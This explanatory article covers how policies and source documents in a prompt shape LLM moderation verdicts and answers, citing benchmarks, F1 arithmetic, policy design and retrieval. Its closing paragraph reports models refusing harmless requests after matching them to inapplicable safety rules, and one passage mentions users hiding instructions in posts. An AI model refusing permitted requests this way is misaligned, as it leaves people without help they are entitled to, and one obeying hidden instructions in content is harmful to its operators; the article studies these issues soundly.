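# How documents supplied in the prompt affect a language model's classifications and factual reliability

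## What happens when a document is placed in a model's prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. With suitable training, the likely continuation of a question is an answer. Many organisations now put documents into the prompt as well. For example, a social network adds its rules on harassment to a user's post, and the model labels the post "violation" or "no violation". A help desk adds its terms and conditions to a customer's question, and the model writes a reply. Engineers use the term grounding for supplying documents and having the model base its output on them. The supplied context may be a policy, a source document, or passages that a search program picked out of a large collection, a step called retrieval.

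A model that labels content under a policy in its prompt is a policy-conditioned classifier. Its operator can change the rules by editing the policy text, whereas a fixed-taxonomy classifier, which detects a set list of categories, needs retraining when a definition changes. Question-answering systems benefit similarly, since replacing a document takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. It is less certain that the output will follow the document, because of how the model computes that output.

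### From prompt to next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

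Each of those probabilities depends on the whole prompt, plus whatever the model has generated so far, and on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training sets. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. For example, with no document in the prompt, "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" makes "Charles" a probable next token, and "Darwin" after it, because the training text included such questions and a great deal of writing about Darwin.

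Training also determines whether a model follows an instruction or just continues the text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable continuation of the text but didn't answer the request. Developers fixed the problem with instruction tuning, which is further training on many instructions paired with good responses. A policy in the prompt relies on this training, because a model without it might continue a list of rules by adding another rule.

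### Why a document changes the output and leaves the weights alone

According to Jurafsky and Martin, putting a document in the prompt changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output). The model is not retrained, so nothing from the document remains in its weights after the conversation ends, and the next conversation must include the document again.

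A document in the prompt influences the model through a part of the network called attention. At each position in the sequence, attention forms a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those most relevant to the current position. The document's tokens add terms to that sum, so the layers that follow apply the same learned weights to different numbers than they would without the document.

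Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out how large a change of weights would have had the same effect. Let a be the output of attention without the document and a′ the output with it. The next layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights W, so the document turns Wa into Wa′. The same result would follow from leaving the document out and adding this to W:

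ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a), which equals Wa′. ΔW is the smallest matrix that does this, and adding it doesn't change how W acts on vectors perpendicular to a. The update is mathematically equivalent to the document's effect and differs from one token position to the next, but the computer never performs it.

So a document acts rather like a very brief retraining. But Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training. It guarantees that the document's effect is equivalent to some change in the weights, but not that the effect is the one the document's author wanted.

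### One expression, two uses

All of this fits into one expression:

P(y | instruction, document, input; weights)

This is the probability of an output y given an instruction, a document and an input such as a post or a question. The semicolon sets apart the weights, which stay fixed between requests.

For a policy classifier, y is one of a few labels. The simplest method compares the probabilities of two tokens, say "violation" and "allowed", at the point where the label should appear. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, use the same form for moderation tasks at Meta. They combine the instruction, the policy and the content in one prompt, and flag the content if the probability of a violation reaches a threshold τ. They set τ using a separate batch of labelled examples, according to which kind of error is more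 harmful.

Many current models write out their reasoning before the label, so the label's probability also depends on that reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that these probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, because the model has often reached its verdict in the reasoning before it writes the label. A probability of 0.99 may therefore mean only that the label agrees with the reasoning. Liu and colleagues get a more useful score by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same content and averaging the label's probability across them.

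For a question answerer, y is a whole string of tokens, and its probability is a product:

P(y | instruction, document, input; weights) = P(y₁ | …) × P(y₂ | …, y₁) × P(y₃ | …, y₁, y₂) × …

The dots stand for the instruction, document, input and weights, which appear in every factor. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a wrong figure early in a reply affects the rest of its sentence.

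The expression does not determine how much the document counts relative to the model's weights. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied context that conflicts with what they learned in training, and concludes that researchers still poorly understood when models use a document. Supplying a document shifts the probabilities, but the shift may be too small to change the answer.

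### A policy defines the answer, a source is evidence for it

A policy and a factual source occupy the same place in the expression, and the network processes both as tokens, but the standard for a correct output is different for each.

A policy defines the correct label. If a forum's rules ban all advertising, an advertisement for a charity is a violation, whatever anyone thinks of the charity. If the rule changes, so does the correct label. For *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark of image moderation under varying policies, human annotators had to judge each image by the policy text and set aside their own preferences and general ideas of what is unsafe. A small clause could reverse the right answer, which made the task hard for people too. According to *CoPE* (2025), platforms generally intend their policies for frontline reviewers to be black-and-white codes that leave as little as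 possible to individual judgement.

A factual source is evidence about its subject and has no such authority over it. If a leaflet gives the wrong dose, that dose is still wrong. The evidence is often very good, but a newer edition or a direct check can show that it is wrong.

A policy can allow more than one label for the same post. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, judge each moderation decision by whether it follows from the written rules. Where the rules permit both "remove" and "approve", a model can disagree with the human moderator without either having broken them.

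### Three questions about one reply

A pharmacy's chatbot brings the two kinds of document together. A customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the chatbot has the manufacturer's leaflet in its prompt. The pharmacy also has a policy. Rule 4 forbids stating doses. Exception 4a permits quoting the supplied leaflet. Suppose that the leaflet's limit is 4,000 mg a day and that the regulator has since lowered the limit to 3,000 mg. (The medicine and the figures are invented.)

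Does the reply break the policy? Does the leaflet support it? Is it true? The answers come apart:

| Limit in the leaflet | Current limit | Limit in the reply | Breaks the policy? | Supported by the leaflet? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | 4,000 mg, quoted | No | Yes | No |
| 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | 5,000 mg | Yes | No | No |
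| 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg, quoted | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the dangerous case because the chatbot did everything its designers wanted and still gave the customer an unsafe figure. In the second row, the model produced the current limit from its weights, which helps the customer but breaks Rule 4.

In all four rows, the replies that follow the policy are also the ones the leaflet supports, because exception 4a happens to refer to the leaflet. Without 4a, the reply in the first row would violate the policy, though its truth and the leaflet's support for it would not change. Similarly, if a current leaflet gives a limit of 3,000 mg, a reply that the customer may take six 500 mg tablets a day is true and supported by the leaflet through simple arithmetic. But the reply is not a quotation, so it breaks the policy on a strict reading of 4a.

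The exception also means that the policy classifier needs the leaflet in its prompt. With only the policy and the chatbot's reply, it cannot distinguish a quotation from something the chatbot made up.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

Longer replies contain several claims, and some may hold up while others fail. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the supplied documents support. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives it as a formula, where C is the set of checkable claims in an output, E the evidence and g a rule for deciding support:

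faithfulness = (1/|C|) × Σ 1{g(c, E) = supported}

The sum counts one for each supported claim. Factual accuracy is the share of claims that are true of the world:

factual accuracy = (1/|C|) × Σ 1{c is true}

The second formula does not include the evidence E. Suppose the chatbot replies that the limit is 4,000 mg a day, that doses should be four hours apart, and that the tablets contain no lactose. If the leaflet contains all three claims and only the limit is out of date, the reply scores 3/3 for faithfulness and 2/3 for factual accuracy. A reply containing only true claims that the leaflet omits would score 0 for faithfulness and 1 for factual accuracy.

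Most of the difficulty is in specifying the rule g. Shared numbers are not enough, since "4,000 mg is a good starting dose" repeats the leaflet's figure but is not supported by the leaflet. A document can also support a claim that uses different words. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which studies summaries, separates sentences that the document explicitly supports from those it only implies, such as the one about six tablets. A reply that only sends the customer to a pharmacist may have no checkable claims, and *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends reporting that fact instead of giving a perfect score. The grading prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering in companies, gives half a point for partial support and counts common knowledge as supported even when no passage contains it. Two systems may therefore have the same faithfulness score under different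 rules.

An answer can also be faithful but fail to help the person who asked. *Orbit AI* (2026), on question answering in companies, describes a response that says evidence is missing when the question was answerable. The response makes no unsupported claim, but it leaves out the expected answer.

Mixing up faithfulness and factual correctness produces measurable errors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person mark 900 model answers as factually correct or not, then had language models judge the same answers against short reference answers. On 300 of them, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 answers and missed one incorrect answer when prompted, in effect, to judge faithfulness. When prompted to judge factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 0.306 to 0.779,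 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the wrongly flagged answers included a true detail that was not in the reference. The references were very short, so a full leaflet would probably leave fewer true details unsupported.

Their test of factual correctness also counts any contradiction of the reference as an error. That is sensible when the reference is right, but the test would mark the true answer, 3,000 mg, as wrong if the reference were the pharmacy's old leaflet.

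Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean following instructions and "factuality" to mean keeping to the information in the policy. Most other papers use "faithfulness" for something closer to the second meaning.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Policy verdicts need different measures. Suppose the pharmacy runs a classifier over 1,000 chatbot replies, 20 of which break the policy. The classifier flags 25 replies, but only 15 of those are violations, so it has wrongly flagged 10 replies and missed the other five violations.

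Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations: 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would be 98.5% here, but a classifier that never flags anything would score 98%. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, warns against accuracy for this reason whenever the thing to detect is rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. Flagging all 1,000 replies gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. Their ordinary average is 0.51, while F1 is about 0.04. Raising the threshold τ produces fewer flags, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

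All three measures depend on knowing which replies are violations. O'Herlihy and Català compared a model's decisions with those of human moderators on a random sample of 26,902 Reddit cases and got an F1 of 45.7%. When a second model checked whether the decisions followed from the written rules, 92.3% passed. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the pass rate includes correctly approved posts and F1 ignores them, and because the pass rate depends on a language model's reading of the rules. More tellingly, the second model found that the rules allowed 79.8% of the decisions that had been counted as missed violations. A low F1 can come from a poor classifier, from moderators who apply unwritten norms, or from a policy that permits both answers.

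## Writing a policy that a model can apply consistently

If a policy permits two answers for the same post, a better model won't make the verdicts consistent. The writer has to rule out one of the answers or leave the choice to a person. Ruling out answers takes a lot of text on a large platform. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words in the social network Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's.

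### The parts of a policy

The policies written for *CoPE*, a small classifier that takes a policy as input, all use the same format. Each defines its subject, lists violations and exceptions, and gives examples of borderline cases. Bluesky's policy also gives the reasons for its rules.

Definitions stop the model from relying on a word's usual meaning. The pharmacy's Rule 4 forbids stating doses but doesn't define a dose, so one model might count "twice a day" as a dose and another might not. *CoPE* gives the example of a ban on "offensive content about protected groups", which a model can apply by general association without reading the rule closely. If the rule instead bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups, the model has to use the text, especially when the list is unusual.

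The list of violations makes the model flag more content. Bluesky's one-sentence definition of "sexual" content mentions suggestive poses and partial nudity. A model could reasonably allow a photo of someone in a sports bra under that definition, but not under the detailed rules Majumdar and colleagues tested, which list sports bras.

Exceptions narrow a category's definition. For example, Bluesky's definition of "rude" covers crude language, which would include swearing about the weather, but the detailed rules exempt crude language that doesn't attack a specific person or group.

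The position of a policy's exceptions can also affect a model's classifications. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a safety policy. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Moving the exceptions into their own section at the front was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four models. It therefore makes sense to settle a policy's layout before testing it, and to retest after moving a paragraph.

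Borderline examples show the model how to tell a violation from an exception. Stating the reasons for the rules gives the model something to apply when no rule fits, but reasons are vaguer than rules and can shift its verdicts in either direction.

### What detailed rules do to the verdicts

Majumdar and colleagues measured the effect of several of these parts with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts from 2025, many with images. It has four groups of 1,000:

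- posts drawn at random
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful
- unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, which should be safe

The benchmark uses nine of Bluesky's labels. Software assigns six of them, including "porn" and "self-harm", by applying fixed thresholds to the scores of a commercial image classifier called Hive. Human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

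Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They had first tried labelling 100 posts and written a shared codebook for edge cases. Their agreement was 0.813 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements concerned the three labels that Bluesky leaves to people. The benchmark has no labels from professional moderators. The annotators judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, 34.6% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts.

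The models then labelled the posts under four versions of the policy: the label definitions alone (242 words), the definitions plus 1,574 words of reasons, the definitions plus 1,198 words of detailed rules, and all three together. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet draft the detailed rules, mostly from Hive's documentation.

With definitions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding only reasons to the definitions also reduced flagging for most models, though not for Gemma 3 or Mistral. Adding reasons to the detailed rules slightly raised flagging for some models.

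Part of the improvement may come from the detailed rules resembling the annotators' codebook. The annotators treated swearing at nobody in particular as safe, and the detailed rules do too, so a model that follows the rules will agree with the annotators more often. The improvement is still useful to a policy writer if the platform wants the same exemptions.

With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system. The deployed system missed 88% of the violations, but everything it flagged was a violation. F1 treats missed violations and false flags alike, so a platform that would rather leave up a rude post than hide an innocent one might not want to switch. On the lookalike posts, Gemini scored 0.83 and the deployed system inevitably scored zero, because the researchers had picked posts that Bluesky hadn't labelled.

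### Why almost half the flags are wrong

Gemini's precision on random posts was only 0.55, mainly because violations are so rare. Of 1,000 random posts, about 27 are unsafe. A recall of 0.67 means that the model finds 18 of them. If those 18 make up 55% of its flags, it flags about 33 posts, 15 of them wrongly. (An appendix to the paper puts the unsafe share at 2.4%, which fits the published scores better. The model would then find 16 of 24 and wrongly flag 13.)

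Those 15 wrong flags come from 973 safe posts, an error rate of about 1.5%. If half of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, a model with the same error rates would find 335 violations and wrongly flag eight posts, for a precision of 0.98. Precision measured on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from ten months of Bluesky, and at an error rate of 1.5% the model would wrongly flag about 17 million of them.

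The scores are also imprecise because unsafe posts are rare. The sample has so few of them that correctly flagging one more or one fewer changes recall by about four percentage points.

### Unchanged verdicts and unused rules

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, two models with downloadable weights, gave the same verdict under all four versions of the policy on 95–96% of random posts. Most random posts are plainly safe under any version, so high agreement doesn't show that the choice of version hardly mattered. The other 4–5% comes to 40 or 50 posts in 1,000, which is more than all the violations in the sample.

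Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, Qwen3.5 never quoted 47.5%, and 40.1% appeared in neither model's quotations. Deleting those rules would be rash, because some concern copyright, phishing or ban evasion, which have little to do with the nine labels. The models also chose their quotations after giving each verdict, so the quotations may not reflect what led to it.

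The quotations are more useful when two models disagree. One post reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and quoted the policy's ban on promoting violence. Qwen3.5 labelled it safe and quoted exemptions for provocative political opinion and harsh criticism. The policy lists those exemptions under the labels for intolerance and rudeness but doesn't specify whether they also apply to threats, an omission that one more sentence would fix.

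In many disagreements, the models quoted different parts of the policy. When Gemma 4 chose "rude" and Qwen3.5 chose "safe", Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition and Qwen3.5 more often quoted the exceptions. People also found such cases hard. When two of the researchers picked the better decision in each of the models' disagreements, they agreed little (kappa = 0.27).

### Rules or past decisions

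A platform could also skip the detailed rules and show the model its past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with ten of Bluesky's decisions for each label, plus ten safe posts. They picked the examples at random, or by how typical they were of their label, or by how similar they were to the post under review. Typical examples worked best. On random posts they compare with the full policy as follows:

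| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Examples made no real difference for Gemini. The other two models found more violations when given examples, but a smaller share of their flags was correct.

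Examples similar to the post gave the worst results. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with similar examples and 13.6% with typical ones, and "rude" was the most common wrong label. A likely reason is that the search finds the violations that most resemble each post, so the prompt puts an innocent post containing a swear word next to ten rude ones. The safe examples came from organisations' accounts, where swearing is presumably less common.

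Examples can also repeat earlier labelling errors. When the annotators reviewed posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged about one in six to be safe, and the examples came from the same stream of labels.

Examples are also expensive, because many contain images. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost about $113 with typical examples and $41 with the full policy. GPT-5.6 Terra cost about $2,001 with typical examples and $63 with the full policy. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with examples.

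Detailed rules seem to be the better choice for most platforms. But the experiment did not test whether a few borderline examples would improve a policy that already has detailed rules, as in the *CoPE* format. To save space, the prompts with examples included only the label definitions, and the examples were typical rather than borderline.

A detailed policy is also of limited use to a model that can't set aside the categories from its training. Llama Guard 4, a fixed-taxonomy classifier that Meta built to check chatbot conversations, scored an F1 of 0.14 on random posts using its own categories, which weren't written for Bluesky. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it still reached only 0.24, while its general-purpose base model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.44 with that policy. Shieldstral, a small safety model trained to accept different policies, scored 0.13 because it flagged a third of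 all random posts.

### Testing the wording with a paraphrase

Writers tend to miss the ambiguities in their own policies, since they know what they meant. The *CoPE* developers looked for ambiguities by labelling the same posts under two wordings of one policy, a method they call Binocular Labeling:

1. A person drafts the policy.
2. A language model, in their case Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it with as many different words as possible and the same meaning, format and length. A person tidies up the result.
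3. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 labels a collection of posts under the paraphrase, and then labels the same posts under the original.
4. People set aside the posts whose two labels match and read the rest. For each one, they decide which label is the more faithful reading of the original policy.
5. They revise the original to remove the ambiguities they found, and return to step 2 with a new paraphrase.
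6. They stop when the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

In this F1, the labels from one wording take the place of the correct ones. It doesn't matter which wording, because swapping them only exchanges precision and recall. Suppose both versions flag the same 90 posts out of 1,000, the original alone flags another 8, and the paraphrase alone flags another 12. Then

F1 = 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 8 + 12) = 0.90

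This falls just short of the target, so the team would read the 20 disputed posts and repeat the process. The formula excludes the 890 posts that neither version flags, so they can't inflate the agreement.

Suppose Rule 4 is "Do not state doses" and its paraphrase is "Do not tell customers how much medicine to take". The reply "no more than twice a day" might pass under one wording and fail under the other. From that disagreement, the writer learns that the rule must specify whether frequency counts as part of a dose.

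The paraphrase itself may be at fault if it accidentally changed the rule. To prevent this, Weng and colleagues had three people check each rewrite on six points, including the rule's scope, its exceptions and how binding it was. The *CoPE* developers only lightly edited their paraphrases.

A score above 0.9 means that most flags stay the same when the policy is reworded, but they can still be wrong. If the pharmacy forgets exception 4a, the paraphrase will lack it too, and the model will flag accurate quotations from the leaflet under both versions. The same tool does all the labelling, so it can misread both wordings in the same way. Reviewers read only the mismatches, so they would never see these errors. Checking a random sample of the matching posts too would catch some of them. Another model may also apply the same policy inconsistently.

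The *CoPE* developers also want human readers to reach 0.9 when they apply a policy independently, though they accept that highly subjective categories may fall short.

### Whether rules can govern a community

Others object to the idea that moderation consists of applying a written policy. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that moderation is part of how a community governs itself. Moderators discuss hard cases, members appeal, and the norms change over time. Volunteers use what they know about the community when they apply a rule. If a model takes over, the community loses that expertise, and its moderators may start wording the rules to suit the model.

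Neumann and colleagues also doubt that a policy in a prompt controls the model reliably, because the developer's instructions take priority and users can hide instructions in their posts. They add that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, and conclude that models should only assist human moderators.

Written policies have an advantage over older automated moderation because members of a community can read them, object to a clause and have it changed the same day. A traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer the rules from labelled examples, as OpenAI explained when it introduced its policy-conditioned classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, so members can't inspect those rules. Communities can also start from existing policies, such as the set on teenagers' safety that OpenAI has released for developers to adapt and revise. The *CoPE* developers hope that cheap policy-conditioned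 classifiers will let small communities enforce their own standards.

This answers the objection only in part. Members can't inspect a policy that the operator keeps secret, and Neumann and colleagues point out that some moderators may keep theirs secret to make evasion harder. The ability to revise a rule also doesn't give anyone a way to appeal a decision, or settle who decides the cases that the rules leave open. A more detailed policy could force one answer on the post about punching Nazis, but somebody has to choose that answer, and the community may want to argue about it first. Neumann and colleagues make a strong case that people should keep the final say. But their paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, so how much communities lose when a model applies their rules is still unknown.

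### When a rule's wording and purpose diverge

Platforms ban slurs to protect the people slurs target. But those people sometimes use the words among themselves, with pride or affection, and a literal ban then removes their posts. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well models recognise such reclaimed use. They took 300 posts, each containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community too. By majority vote, about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

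Eight language models and an older toxicity classifier agreed with these labels little better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts and was negative for nearly every system on posts with the n-word. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

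Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, even though its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which on a fair reading leaves out reclaimed slurs. Google's ShieldGemma had the same problem, but there the policy's wording was at fault because it explicitly prohibits racial slurs.

Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the exception mostly made it more lenient towards slurs in general, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The probability it gave to a violation fell by an average of 0.06 for derogatory posts and 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two falls were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. Raising the threshold τ would have had a similar effect.

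Chance and Chang put the definitions in the prompt for the general-purpose models. F1 rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models used words from the definitions in their explanations, and even used words from the definition of reclaimed use to explain why a post was derogatory. The longer prompt, unlike the shorter one, also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had. Some of the gains may therefore come from this assumption rather than from the definitions.

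All of these models are small or fairly old, and newer ones may read such posts better. But whether a slur is friendly often depends on who wrote it, and the post may contain no sign of that. The *CoPE* developers avoided this problem by leaving out any rule that requires guessing an author's intentions. A platform with a rule against slurs can't do the same, but it can supply more context, such as the surrounding conversation, or follow Chance and Chang's suggestion and send posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers.

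## Finding and selecting the passages to supply

Even a well-worded exception has no effect if it isn't in the prompt. An operator with a single policy can supply the whole text every time, since even Meta's 26,298-word policy fits in the prompt of a current model. A pharmacy with leaflets for thousands of medicines can't supply them all, so it needs a search program to pick the right passages. A platform that wants to show the model its most relevant past decisions needs one too.

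### How the search works

A typical system goes through five steps:

1. It splits the documents into passages.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Training gives similar vectors to a question and the passages that answer it.
3. The encoder turns the incoming question or post into a vector too. The system scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results.
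4. A slower model reads the question together with each of the top-scoring passages and reranks them.
5. The system puts the best k passages in the prompt, where k is often 5 or 10.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is simple, but it can separate a rule from its exception. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists alternatives, including overlapping windows and "small-to-big" splitting, in which the system searches short passages and then supplies the longer section around the best match.

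Many systems also run a keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, which ranks passages higher for sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. Neither kind of search is always better, so testing both on one's own documents is worthwhile. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that vector search consistently beat BM25 on Korean questions about statutes, because people's wording differs from the law's. *When Rules Learn* (2026) found that BM25 did better on a benchmark of Chinese court cases, where exact legal terms matter more. Combining the two methods doesn't always help, and in *Beyond Case Law* it made the results slightly worse.

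Rewriting the search query can also improve retrieval. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, a language model rewrote each case as three to five separate legal questions before the search. This tripled recall at 50, the share of the needed legal provisions that appear among the top 50 results. The facts of a case share little vocabulary with the law that governs them, and the rewritten questions are closer to the law's wording.

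### The original formula and what has changed

Lewis and colleagues combined the search and the language model in one expression:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage. The search gives each passage a weight p(z|x), proportional to the exponential of its inner product with the question. The language model then computes the probability of the answer given the question and that one passage. In practice, the sum covers only the top k passages.

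Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot for the daily limit, and the search finds the leaflet's sections for adults and for children. Their inner products are 3.0 and 1.6, which give weights of about 0.80 and 0.20. If the model answers "4,000 mg" with probability 0.9 given the adult section and 0.1 given the children's section, the total probability of that answer is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.

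Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together, so that the system learned to give more weight to passages that made the right answer more probable. It correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in one standard test, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that was given no passages.

Most current systems put all k passages in one prompt and compute p(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ). The weights no longer enter this calculation and only determine which passages are included and in what order. This is an improvement for policies because, under the original formula, the model received one passage at a time, so a rule and its exception never appeared together if they were in different passages.

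Current models can also search in several steps. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model works out what information it needs, calls a search tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A model that reads "except as permitted by 4a" can look up 4a.

Careful selection can be slow. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, gave a model notes drawn from other questions to help it answer difficult science questions. When an ordinary search chose the notes, the model answered 64.7% of the questions correctly and took about 17 seconds on each. When a language model chose them, accuracy rose to 78.0%, but each question took about 77 seconds, most of which went to choosing the notes.

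### Why exceptions go missing

Policies are harder to search than encyclopaedias because the clause that settles a case may share almost no words with it. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which studies legal passages that refer to one another, gives an example in Danish. A public employee posted abroad to keep an institution running might ask about a daily allowance of 300 kroner for service in difficult areas. The clause that settles the question states only that a numbered item in subsection 1 doesn't apply to employees covered by § 2, no. 3. It doesn't mention the allowance, the posting or the institution.

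A similar problem arises when a later text overrides an earlier one. On 122 questions about overruled decisions of the US Supreme Court, vector search scored 0.172 in *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), because it ranked the original ruling above the one that overruled it. BM25 scored 0.893, since a court that overrules a case cites it by name. BM25 wouldn't help much with a social media post, which is unlikely to cite Rule 4.

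To see how much this matters, suppose a post falls under both a rule and its exception, and the search finds each of them 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, both arrive in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Out of 1,000 such posts:

| What reaches the prompt | Posts |
|---|---|
| Rule and exception | 810 |
| Rule only | 90 |
| Exception only | 90 |
| Neither | 10 |

The 90 posts for which the model was given only the rule are the most worrying, because it will probably flag them, and would be right to do so based on that text.

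Misses may not be independent. If the search misses each of two clauses 10% of the time, it retrieves both in 90% of cases when the misses always coincide, and in 80% when they never do. An oddly worded post may make both clauses hard to find, which pushes the figure towards 90%, while competition for the same k places pushes it towards 80%. For a verdict that needs three clauses, the search retrieves all three in 73% of cases if the misses are independent, and in 70% at worst.

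Storing a rule and its exceptions as one passage is the simplest remedy, but it fails when the exception is in another part of the document. In that case, the system can follow cross-references. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system that searches the 725 articles of the Japanese Civil Code. It takes the ten best matches and adds every article those cite, for a total of 11 to 17 articles. *Beyond Case Law* found that following the links between statutes recovered articles that vector search had missed.

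But a policy's rules often don't cite their exceptions. The Danish exception cites the rule, for example, so a system that finds the rule also has to look up which clauses cite it.

Instructions to the model can't replace finding the right passages. The prompt in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) tells the model to look for exceptions and provisos and include them in its grounds. That should help when the model would otherwise overlook an exception in the supplied text, but the same prompt restricts the model to that text, so the instruction can't recover an exception that the search missed.

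A search can also return too much, because one that always returns the k nearest passages does so even when none of them applies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, tested this with 107 safety rules for chatbots. When the system added retrieved rules to every request, the models tended to match harmless requests to rules that didn't apply, and refused those requests.

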